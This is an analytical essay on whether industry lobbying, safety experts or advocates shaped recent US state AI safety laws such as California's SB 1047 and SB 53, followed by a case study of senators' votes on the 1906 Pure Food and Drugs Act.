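R Street mentions a motive that makes the columns even harder to separate. Some companies may want a law because they expect a harsher one if they stay out of the process. Such a company would lobby for a bill to pass, as predicted in the first column, but would also want it to be weak, as predicted in the second. This is closer to AI Now's complaint than to Sacks's, since the company would have preferred no law and has no interest in hurting its competitors.

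The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would face fewer costs without safety laws, and he too has allies who sincerely believe in open technology. Much the same evidence could support a bootleggers-and-Baptists account of the opposition to regulation.

### What policy experts saw

The best-known study of capture in American AI policy mostly supports the second claim. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024, before any of the three states had passed its law. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

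Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A good law that a company successfully lobbied for therefore doesn't count, nor does a bad law that a legislature wrote without industry influence. Their definition is broader than the way people like Andreessen use the term, because it includes lobbying for weak rules.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The researchers used the term to mean steering which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions seem normal. For instance, a company might argue that regulation would help China win a race, or publish a voluntary safety policy that becomes the starting point for a law. Interviewees mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with legislators, in 13 interviews. In 10, they mentioned academic capture, in which companies use money, computing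 power or jobs to influence academics, who in turn influence policymakers. In 9, they mentioned information management, in which companies choose what to reveal about their systems.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had no commercial success to protect yet, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they would have little new to do and their competitors would have to catch up.

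Interviews like these measure what well-placed people believe about influence. An expert may know that a lobbyist took a senator's staff to dinner, but she can't observe the bill that the senator would have written otherwise. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, which shows that belief in its influence is common but not how many clauses it changed. The interviewer also showed people a list of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews probably undercount quiet methods. Nobody reported companies making private threats, but people outside the companies would not necessarily hear about them.

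Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most lobbying leaves no public record, and they checked the interviews against the records that exist. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. These figures measure effort, but Baumgartner and colleagues had found that money and staff are weak predictors of who wins in Washington. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it is while the debates continue.

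News coverage gives a similar picture, with similar limits. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, checked 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. People make all three arguments to avoid rules. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the study, the articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, so they are not about the American state laws. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

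### Regulating before the industry is strong

Even if companies are the main influence on a law, their influence may depend on when legislators act. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Governments learn what harm a technology does mostly by letting people use it. But the industry grows as people use the technology, and becomes an interest group that can block the rules the government has learned are needed.

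Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the first year a legislature can pass any rule it likes but has only a 30 per cent chance of choosing a good one. Its chance of ending up with a good rule is then 30 per cent. By the third year, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing well and a 70 per cent chance of overcoming the industry, which gives a 35 per cent chance of a good rule. By the sixth year, those chances are 80 and 20 per cent, which gives 16 per cent. In this example, the legislature does best by acting in the third year, even though it would know more by the sixth.

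Callander thinks market size turns into political power only through the number of votes that depend on the industry, public sympathy for it, its money, and where its voters live. He also thinks the first companies to gain political power will use it to keep regulators away and to lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods and shut out newcomers with different ones. Both are forms of capture, and the same company may be responsible for both.

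He suggests two remedies. The legislature could assign AI to a particular agency before the industry is strong enough to seek out a friendly one. Or it could keep the sources of political power apart, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs. He adds that if the industry splits politically, companies may have more reason to reveal what they privately know about the technology when they lobby.

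The chapter presents no data, and the first few years of American law do not fit its argument very neatly. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, and Illinois went further than California in 2026 by requiring yearly audits. The chapter's argument implies that laws should have become weaker and harder to pass over this period, because AI companies were much richer in July 2026 than in September 2024. Callander's list of channels could explain the mismatch, since an industry can grow richer and lose the public's sympathy at the same time. The industry had also split over the Illinois bill.

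Regulating early also has drawbacks. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, has pointed out that several early laws and proposals identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Companies then began using extra training after the main run to make models much better at reasoning, and many of the thresholds missed models that were clearly at the frontier. Callander's theory suggests that mistakes like this could be hard to fix later, because companies that benefit from the old threshold may by then be strong enough to defend it.

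### Lobbying by other industries

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, all of whom might lose work to AI. A single agency with power over every advanced model would be a "chokepoint" where any of them could slow the technology down, for example by demanding that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball doesn't think the main danger is technology companies lobbying for rules that shut out competitors, because they have rarely done so in recent decades.

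Stigler found such a case in the limits that states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, since trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances.

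The railways did this through state laws, without a national trucking regulator. That weakens Ball's case against a central agency specifically. His example of a rule about professional review also comes from a state legislature, in a Nevada bill. He would answer that legislatures are the right place to settle these disputes, because elected politicians have to weigh the interests of consumers against those of professions in public, while an agency can present the decision as a technical one.

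Ball would rather have private bodies certify AI developers, with government supervising those bodies. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by their users. But developers could favour the certifier with the weakest requirements. Ball includes safeguards against this, but Wei and colleagues list the capture of private auditors and standards bodies as a risk, and some of their interviewees doubted that AI auditors were independent enough.

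The argument does little to explain the laws passed so far, because a lawyer who fears losing clients to a chatbot gains nothing from a rule about biological weapons. Ball's warning applies better to what might happen if a state or Congress gave a regulator general authority over AI.

### Safety research as an argument against law

Companies can also resist regulation by showing how much they already do for safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in front of a wildfire so that the fire runs out of fuel. A voluntary safety policy might similarly reduce the demand for a law.

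Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on their voluntary policies, but describe the science of testing as too young to support firm legal requirements. When California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. The companies then fund more research on testing, which makes their policies look more credible and gives legislators another reason to wait.

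A company can honestly believe that a safety test is useful while it can revise the test every few months, and also that the test should not be fixed in a statute. Yew and Judge accept that the safety methods they discuss may work and that companies may describe them accurately, but they argue that a method can protect the public and also help a company avoid regulation.

They say less about whether such arguments changed any law. Their best example is open-source software, which Google asked the EU to leave out of the AI Act in 2021, arguing that it was important for innovation. The final act did include an exemption. But Wei and colleagues describe the French start-up Mistral also lobbying for a provision that would have exempted it, and a small company asking for relief from a rule is little evidence of a cartel.

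In SB 53, California's legislature cited companies' voluntary policies and made such policies a legal duty. If companies meant the policies to prevent legislation, they did not succeed in California. The companies may still have gained from writing them first, because a law modelled on their existing practice required few changes.

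## The case that experts and advocates drove the rules

Both companies and researchers had proposed what a safety law might contain. In July 2023, a group of 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed risk assessments, disclosure to government, whistleblower protection and a threshold based on computing power. SB 53, which Newsom signed more than two years later, contains a version of each, as one would expect if experts and advocates drove the law.

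### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the term "epistemic community" its usual meaning. In *Introduction* (1992), he wrote that members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they think will make people better off.

Members of an interest group can share a goal without sharing a theory of how the world works. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, but he expected an interest group to carry on. In the politics of whaling, he counted the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, but not the managers of the whaling industry or the environmental campaigners.

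Experts matter most when politicians are uncertain. A minister in the 1980s couldn't sensibly decide whether to ban chlorofluorocarbons until somebody explained what they did to the ozone layer, and the explanation did much to determine what she wanted. Politicians often notice they need such help only after a crisis. Experts can then narrow the choice by pointing out which options would not work. Haas accepted that politicians also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to share the blame if it goes wrong.

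Experts also need authority and access, since anybody can offer advice to an uncertain politician. Their training and reputation give them authority, which helps them get a hearing and makes it harder for others to compete. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collected further conditions from two decades of research. Experts tend to persuade when they can reach the top decision-makers, when they shape the initial terms of a debate as well as the final decision, when they are more united than their rivals, when they have respected numbers to show, and when their proposals fit the way institutions already work.

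AI safety researchers met several of these conditions in 2023. ChatGPT had just made AI a political issue, and Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes how safety organisations saw an opportunity and worked hard to use it. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes their influence to practical proposals that governments could add to existing rules, and to tests that gave numerical results. But there were few numbers on the worst risks, because those catastrophes had not happened.

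It is less clear that they pass Haas's test. In December 2024, Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, wrote that advocacy had given some decision-makers too urgent a sense of the danger from AI-designed pathogens, and that the advocates who had stressed this risk lost credibility when later evidence suggested it was still limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, claims a better record. It says researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them, though this is the researchers' assessment of themselves. In any case, Haas's test depends less on whether the warnings came true than on whether the people giving them changed their advice when the evidence changed.

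An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, describes the AI safety field as an epistemic community. The field has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it relies on close networks, shared jargon and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues saw a risk that everyone in it would think alike. Cross expects a cohesive group to be more persuasive to outsiders. If both are right, cohesion helped AI safety researchers win over legislators but also made it harder for them to notice their mistakes.

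### From a research paper to state law

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that frontier models needed rules of their own because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread fast. They were writing about the next generation of models and did not think those then in use were dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale.

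They gave four examples of such abilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition of catastrophic risk in the state laws covers all of these except disinformation.

| Proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* | What the state laws contain |
|---|---|
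| Assess each model for dangerous abilities | Large developers must do this under a published framework and summarise the results |
| Let outside experts examine models | A yearly audit, in Illinois only |
| Tell regulators about development | Reports on new models and on critical incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | In California and Illinois |
| Identify frontier models partly by training compute | A threshold of 10^26 operations |
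| Release models according to standard protocols based on their risk | Each developer writes its own rules |
| Give a supervisor enforcement powers, or license frontier models | Fines, but no licences |

The states adopted the parts of the proposal that produce information and left out most of the parts that would have let someone stop a release. Their incident reporting rules partly match the proposal. The paper's summary contains general recommendations for disclosure and monitoring, while the laws set deadlines in hours or days for reporting particular events.

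The compute threshold is easier to trace. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might start with models trained using "some very large amount of computational resources". In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all put the same number into law. The researchers had warned that their definition was not precise enough for regulation, and that its scope should also reflect better data and new algorithms. Ball later complained that thresholds missed models improved by extra training, which was the kind of problem the researchers had expected.

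None of this proves that legislators worked from the paper, because the same ideas were circulating in company policies and at conferences. Not all of its authors were independent of the industry, either. Eight of the 24, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The acknowledgements include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. The paper states that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement. Still, if the paper is evidence of expert influence, it is also evidence of company influence, at least on the ideas.

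### Academics, company researchers, nonprofits and campaigners

Different parts of the AI safety community contributed different things to the legislation. University researchers brought authority, because a warning from a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, gives a legislator political cover that a lobbyist can't provide. Company researchers knew what the newest models could do and which precautions were practical, though they also had to consider their employers. Safety nonprofits had staff who could spend months on the details of a bill. Civil-society campaigners had members and connections to unions and other groups that legislators already listened to.

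The three sponsors of SB 1047 illustrate the division of labour. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from its side, presumes that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, claimed about a thousand members worldwide. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. According to the blog, someone seems to have made a deal to combine the two wish lists in one bill.

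Haas's concept does not really cover a deal like that. Encode Justice also recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball, quoted in the blog, observed that some of them dismissed the risk of catastrophe but backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. They shared the researchers' goal but not their beliefs about causes. Some of the critics whom Cross reviews argue that experts succeed only as part of a political coalition, and then by bargaining like everyone else. SB 1047 fits their argument. The experts therefore probably deserve more credit for the bill's definitions than for the votes it received.

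### Who paid

Olson's theory allows for a donor who cares enough about a problem to pay for everyone's campaign. For AI safety, that donor was mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who with his wife Cari Tuna funds Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million to the center in November 2022 and lists three others, of $4.03 million, $1.43 million and $1.87 million. The four grants total about $12.5 million. This is not a lobbying budget, since one of the grants paid for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and the center also did technical research.

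Open Philanthropy's last grant to the Center for AI Safety was an "exit grant" in October 2023, meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). The center's largest known funder was therefore ending its support when the center co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy directed the campaign, although its money had helped build the organisation that ran it.

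The other large funder, Omidyar Network, had different concerns. The philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, it announced more than $30 million for AI in 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that some of it would pay the Economic Security Project and a Vanderbilt University group to develop proposals, including public options for generative AI. CalCompute is a proposal of that kind. Omidyar Network later said it had invested over $10 million in California-based organisations in 18 months. It named Economic Security Project Action, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California among its partners there, and thanked all three, among other groups, for their work on SB 53.

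Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Pluribus News that Omidyar's method was to fund several nonprofits that create "an echo chamber". He has a point, because a list of fifty supporting organisations gives a legislator weaker evidence of independent opinion if a few donors fund many of them. But Common Sense Media and Common Cause existed long before the grants, and the unions that supported SB 53 get most of their money from members' dues.

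Donors also paid for people working inside the federal government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were all helping the majority leader with AI legislation, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government.

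Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Granted AI, a website that compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which is about 98 per cent of the foundation money it found for Horizon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the institute, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service.

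Horizon argues in its defence that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. Critics quoted by Politico replied that the fellows would draw attention to distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Both sides assumed that the fellows had a lot of influence. Yet the binding laws that followed came from the states, not Congress. The fellows may have shaped federal proposals that failed, or spread ideas that state legislators picked up later, but placing staff in Washington explains the existing laws rather poorly.

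### Disagreement among experts

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported SB 1047. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. If the most distinguished people in the field disagreed, it is hard to see how experts as a group could have driven the rules.

Haas answers that a profession and an epistemic community are different things. Economists are a profession, but Keynesian economists can be an epistemic community, with a shared theory and a programme that follows from it. Researchers who expect severe harm from AI could also be one. This distinction saves the concept but creates a problem, because a politician then has to choose between groups of experts, and her reasons may be political.

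Experts also helped to defeat SB 1047. Li warned in Fortune that the bill would damage open-source AI, and Nancy Pelosi cited Li's authority when she opposed it. After vetoing the bill, Newsom chose Li as one of his advisers on AI policy. Cross expects a group of experts to find it harder to succeed when others offer conflicting evidence, and this may partly explain why California ended up with a disclosure law. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree that its developer should disclose what it has tested.

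Other researchers thought the safety community was focused on the wrong harms. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the community's influence moved the EU's AI Act away from the safety of people and towards the safety of the AI. By 2026 there was broad agreement on research priorities, set out in the Singapore Consensus. This only partly answers the objection, because it is easier to agree on what to study than on what to require by law.

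### Financial stakes

A donor can influence expert advice without asking anyone to change their mind. If ten researchers hold different views about AI risk and a foundation funds the three who worry most, those three can hire assistants, publish more and travel to the state capital. A legislator who meets them hears sincere opinions, but the foundation has in effect chosen which opinions the legislator hears.

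Open Philanthropy also gave $863,143 to a Princeton project led by Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI catastrophe, to develop a test of how well AI can do AI research. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the argument, though one grant does not make its funding balanced overall. Funders also have investments to consider. Omidyar Network and two other foundations bought small stakes in Anthropic for a combined $7.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor and SF foundations commit $25 million*, and Anthropic later supported SB 53, which Omidyar also endorsed. Omidyar explained that it wanted workers to have a say in how companies deploy AI. The $7.5 million is also less than Omidyar was giving away in California alone.

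The sharpest dispute concerned Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Opponents said he had a conflict of interest because he held equity in Gray Swan, which sells safety and security services for AI models, while his center was promoting a bill that would have made developers hire auditors. Hendrycks gave up the equity, which Astral Codex Ten valued at about $20 million, and the blog cited this as proof that he was incorruptible. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which supported the bill.

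Hendrycks's stake gave him a reason to want audits, and critics were right to raise it. It does not explain why he worked on AI safety, since Open Philanthropy was already funding his center for that purpose in 2022. Giving up $20 million is fairly good evidence that he cared more about the bill than about the money, though it can't show what he would have advised if he had never owned the shares. The same reasoning applies to Li. She had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen's firm, which campaigned against SB 1047. The blog quotes an article criticizing Fortune and Pelosi for not mentioning this. Both Hendrycks and Li had financial interests that matched their sincere opinions, which is common in a field where many experts own companies.

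### Work for auditors

Auditors gain customers when a law requires developers to hire them, and they face fewer competitors when auditors must meet state requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws on AI auditing that California passed in September 2026. SB 813 lets outside bodies earn a state designation as "independent verification organizations" by showing expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

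Neither fits the theory perfectly. SB 813 gives verifiers a credential but does not require any developer to buy an evaluation. Demand would have to come from other laws, such as the audit duty in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would require an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months. If such duties spread, organisations that already hold a designation will be well placed to get the work. Connecticut has also set up a pilot programme for up to five verifiers.

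Some of the support for verification comes from people who stand to gain from it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organisations, found in its own survey that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, and they argue that verification should extend beyond frontier models to the many companies that merely use AI, which would be a much larger market. But they do not recommend it for every system, and they want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out, which would reduce evaluators' freedom to court clients.

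They also give a good reason for wanting verifiers with legal standing. Developers now largely decide who tests their models, what the testers may see and what they may publish, and an auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news. Auditors' interest in paid work therefore overlaps with the public's interest in honest checks, until the profession starts asking for unnecessary ones. California and New York passed their safety laws in 2025 without requiring developers to hire an auditor, which limits how much the auditors' interest in paid work can explain.

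### Who supplies evidence to regulators

If experts influence policy through knowledge, they should at least be the ones supplying it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract every source the remaining comments cited, and checked the results against 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

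Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited sources less often than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About 42 per cent of the research that commenters cited had not yet been peer-reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between the groups.

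Over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. The 38 were made up of 13 civil-society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When one of these organisations sends a regulator a well-referenced comment, most of the sources may be its own earlier work.

Tran and colleagues conclude that civil-society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before a regulator. Their data can't quite support that, because they counted citations without recording what each comment argued, and a group can cite fifty sources that all favour the same policy. The results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, at least in public comments, though companies can still do so in private meetings.

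The study did not measure whether the evidence changed any rule. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules, and that agencies leave the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cite a comment. Experts may therefore supply most of the research but get less of what they ask for than others do. State legislators, who passed the binding safety laws, do not even have to reply to the comments they receive.

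## How the three explanations were tested on the 1906 food and drug law

On June 30, 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled food, drink and medicine from interstate trade. Distillers, doctors, women's clubs and a government chemist had all campaigned for it, so supporters of almost any theory of regulation can find evidence for their view in its history. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2006) tried to separate the theories by comparing senators' votes before and after a wave of press exposés.

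The first two explanations were consumer demand and industry lobbying. The third was that officials who wanted larger budgets and journalists who wanted readers may have worked together to alarm the public. It resembles the case for expertise and advocacy, but gives the experts self-interested motives.

### Who wanted the law

Whiskey makers were on both sides. Straight whiskey got its colour and taste from years in charred oak barrels. Makers of blended or "rectified" whiskey could imitate both in days by adding burnt sugar and flavouring to nearly pure alcohol. Blended whiskey was cheaper and was taking customers from the straight distillers, who wanted a law requiring blenders to label their product as a mixture. The blenders' trade association fought such bills because it feared its members would have to reveal trade secrets.

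Makers of patent medicines, the remedies sold directly to the public under brand names, had more to lose. One such remedy, Peruna, was 28 per cent alcohol, cost eight and a half cents to make and sold for a dollar, according to Regier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*. The manufacturers' association had contracts with some 15,000 newspapers. These contracts cancelled its advertising if the newspaper's state banned the medicines, which gave publishers a reason to oppose such laws. The American Medical Association wanted the medicines regulated. Its members worried about patients' health, but they also competed with the medicines for patients' money.

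Large food companies had a different reason to want a federal law. Nearly every state had its own food law by 1900, and the director of a Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that he needed a lawyer for each state to know the rules. A single national law would be cheaper to follow and might override the strictest state laws. Companies that used preservatives, however, feared that federal officials would single them out.

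Women's organisations did much of the campaigning. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in patent medicines. The General Federation of Women's Clubs set up a pure food committee in 1904, which wrote about two thousand letters. The Congressional Record (1906) lists a petition for the bill from 42,000 women.

Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, connected many of these groups. From 1902 he fed borax and other preservatives to a "poison squad" of young volunteers from the department and reported the effects on their digestion. He spoke regularly at women's clubs, and his Bureau of Chemistry supplied campaigners with analyses of patent medicines. The bureau would enforce any federal law, so he had a professional stake in the bill he was promoting. Some state officials opposed him, partly because a federal law might make their jobs redundant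 and partly because they thought he was too close to certain manufacturers.

For years these groups blocked one another. Regier reports that members of Congress introduced 190 measures to protect consumers of food and drugs between 1879 and June 1906. Eight became law, and 141 went no further after they were introduced. Cottonseed oil producers stopped one general food bill in the House in 1892 because hog farmers were using it to attack lard that contained cottonseed oil. By 1900, makers of two rival kinds of baking powder were so opposed that any wording would have offended one side. Capture theory does not easily explain cases like this, in which two halves of an industry want opposite laws.

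In October 1905, Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's* magazine on the alcohol, opiates and false promises in patent medicines. He had worked closely with Wiley on the articles. Women's groups and other consumers then petitioned Congress in large numbers for regulation, and the American Medical Association reprinted the series for doctors, who also lobbied. In February 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel he had hoped would win sympathy for workers in Chicago packing houses, and which also described the rotten meat there.

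### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap compared recorded Senate votes from before and after these exposés. Most earlier bills had never reached a vote, or had reached one without a record of how each senator voted. The only usable earlier vote they found was in 1903, on whether to take up a bill very similar to the later act. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32 per cent in that vote to 71 per cent on February 21, 1906, when the Senate passed the act.

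For each vote, they ran a probit regression, a method for estimating how the probability of a yes vote depends on several factors. It gives every senator a score, which is a constant plus the sum of the measured characteristics of the senator and his state, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The probability of a yes vote is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, −1 means 16 per cent, and 1 means 84 per cent.

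In 1903 the coefficient for coming from a straight whiskey state was 2.23. For a senator who would otherwise have scored −1, coming from such a state would have raised his score to 1.23 and his chance of voting yes from 16 to 89 per cent.

| Characteristic | Coefficient in 1903 | Coefficient in 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine production per resident, in dollars | −0.73 (significant) | −0.20 (not significant) |
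| Temperance union dues, relative to population | 1.30 (not significant) | 3.87 (significant) |
| Straight whiskey state | 2.23 (significant) | 1.94 (significant) |
| Blended whiskey state | −6.76 (significant) | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Physicians per 1,000 residents | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.63 (weakly significant) |
| Large food manufacturer in the state | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.96 (not significant) |
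| Republican senator | 0.51 (not significant) | 1.89 (weakly significant) |

In the table, an estimate is significant if it would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time when the true effect is zero. For weakly significant results, the threshold is 10 per cent. The regressions also took account of each senator's general ideology and the strength of evangelical Protestantism in his state.

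In 1903, an extra dollar of patent medicine production per resident lowered an average senator's chance of voting yes by about 14 percentage points. By 1906 the effect had shrunk to 4 points. The temperance union's influence seems to have grown. When its dues were one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between a state and the average), a yes vote was 5 points more likely in 1903 and 15 points more likely in 1906.

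Law and Libecap concluded that all three explanations were partly right. Senators from straight whiskey states supported the law at both votes, which is consistent with producers wanting to hurt their rivals. The temperance union, their main measure of organised consumers, mattered only after the exposés. They therefore credited the press and its allies in Wiley's bureau with rousing consumers and making it politically risky for senators to keep protecting patent medicines.

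### How far the votes support the conclusion

Something clearly changed between 1903 and 1906, but the regressions are weaker evidence about what it was.

A coefficient can become statistically significant without changing much. The temperance union's two coefficients had standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, of 0.95 and 1.34. If the two votes were independent, a gap as large as the one between these coefficients would arise by chance about one time in eight. For the patent medicine coefficients, it would be about one time in six. These figures are rough because many of the same senators took part in both votes, but neither change is large enough to support the argument by itself.

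The whiskey results depend on only 14 senators. Law and Libecap classified Illinois, Indiana and Ohio as blended whiskey states, with six senators, and Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania as straight whiskey states, with eight. The extreme coefficient of −6.76 probably means that none of the six senators from blended whiskey states voted yes in 1903. If so, the method can't meaningfully estimate the size of the effect, though it still shows which side they were on. The support from the straight whiskey states' senators could also be due to something else those four states had in common.

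A bigger problem is that the 1906 regression may mostly compare senators who voted yes with senators who were absent. Voteview, a database of votes in Congress, records that the Senate passed the bill by 63 to 4, which is 94 per cent of those who voted, not 71 per cent. The lower figure would make sense if Law and Libecap grouped absent senators with those who voted no. The 1903 figure fits the same explanation, since Regier gives the result as 28 to 32. If so, only about four of the 26 or so senators on the "no" side of the 1906 regression voted against the bill.

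A senator could quietly oppose the food and drug bill by staying away from the vote. Regier writes that it had become dangerous to oppose such bills openly, and that the business interests fought on "mostly under cover". But a senator could also be absent because he was ill or travelling, and the data don't distinguish these absences from deliberate ones.

The two votes were also on different questions. In 1903 senators voted on whether to take up a bill in the last days of a Congress, and in 1906 they voted on whether to pass one. A senator who liked the bill in 1903 might still have preferred to spend the remaining time on something else, so some of the increase in yes votes could have come from this difference rather than from senators changing their minds about food and drugs.

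President Roosevelt asked Congress for a food and drug law on December 5, 1905, between the two votes, and Republicans became more likely to support one. Law and Libecap attribute this to his efforts after the publication of *The Jungle*. A socialist weekly had already serialised the novel, but it went on sale only five days before the Senate voted, according to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* (2021), so his December message is a more likely cause. The *Collier's* articles may have helped persuade Roosevelt that the issue was popular, in which case the press influenced the senators through him. But two votes aren't enough to tell whether he would have asked for the law without the articles.

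The regressions contain no measure of the press or of Wiley's bureau. Law and Libecap infer the influence of both from the difference between the two votes, so anything else that happened in those three years could explain that difference. A stronger test would use the number of *Collier's* subscribers in each state. If the articles mattered, support should have risen most where the most people read them.

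Even the measure of consumer demand, temperance union dues, is doubtful. Women in most states could not vote in 1906, and state legislatures still chose senators. A state with high dues had many organised campaigners, but its voters may have cared no more about food than voters elsewhere. The union also had its own reason to dislike patent medicines, one that many buyers would not have shared. The result therefore supports an explanation based on organised advocacy at least as well as one based on public demand.

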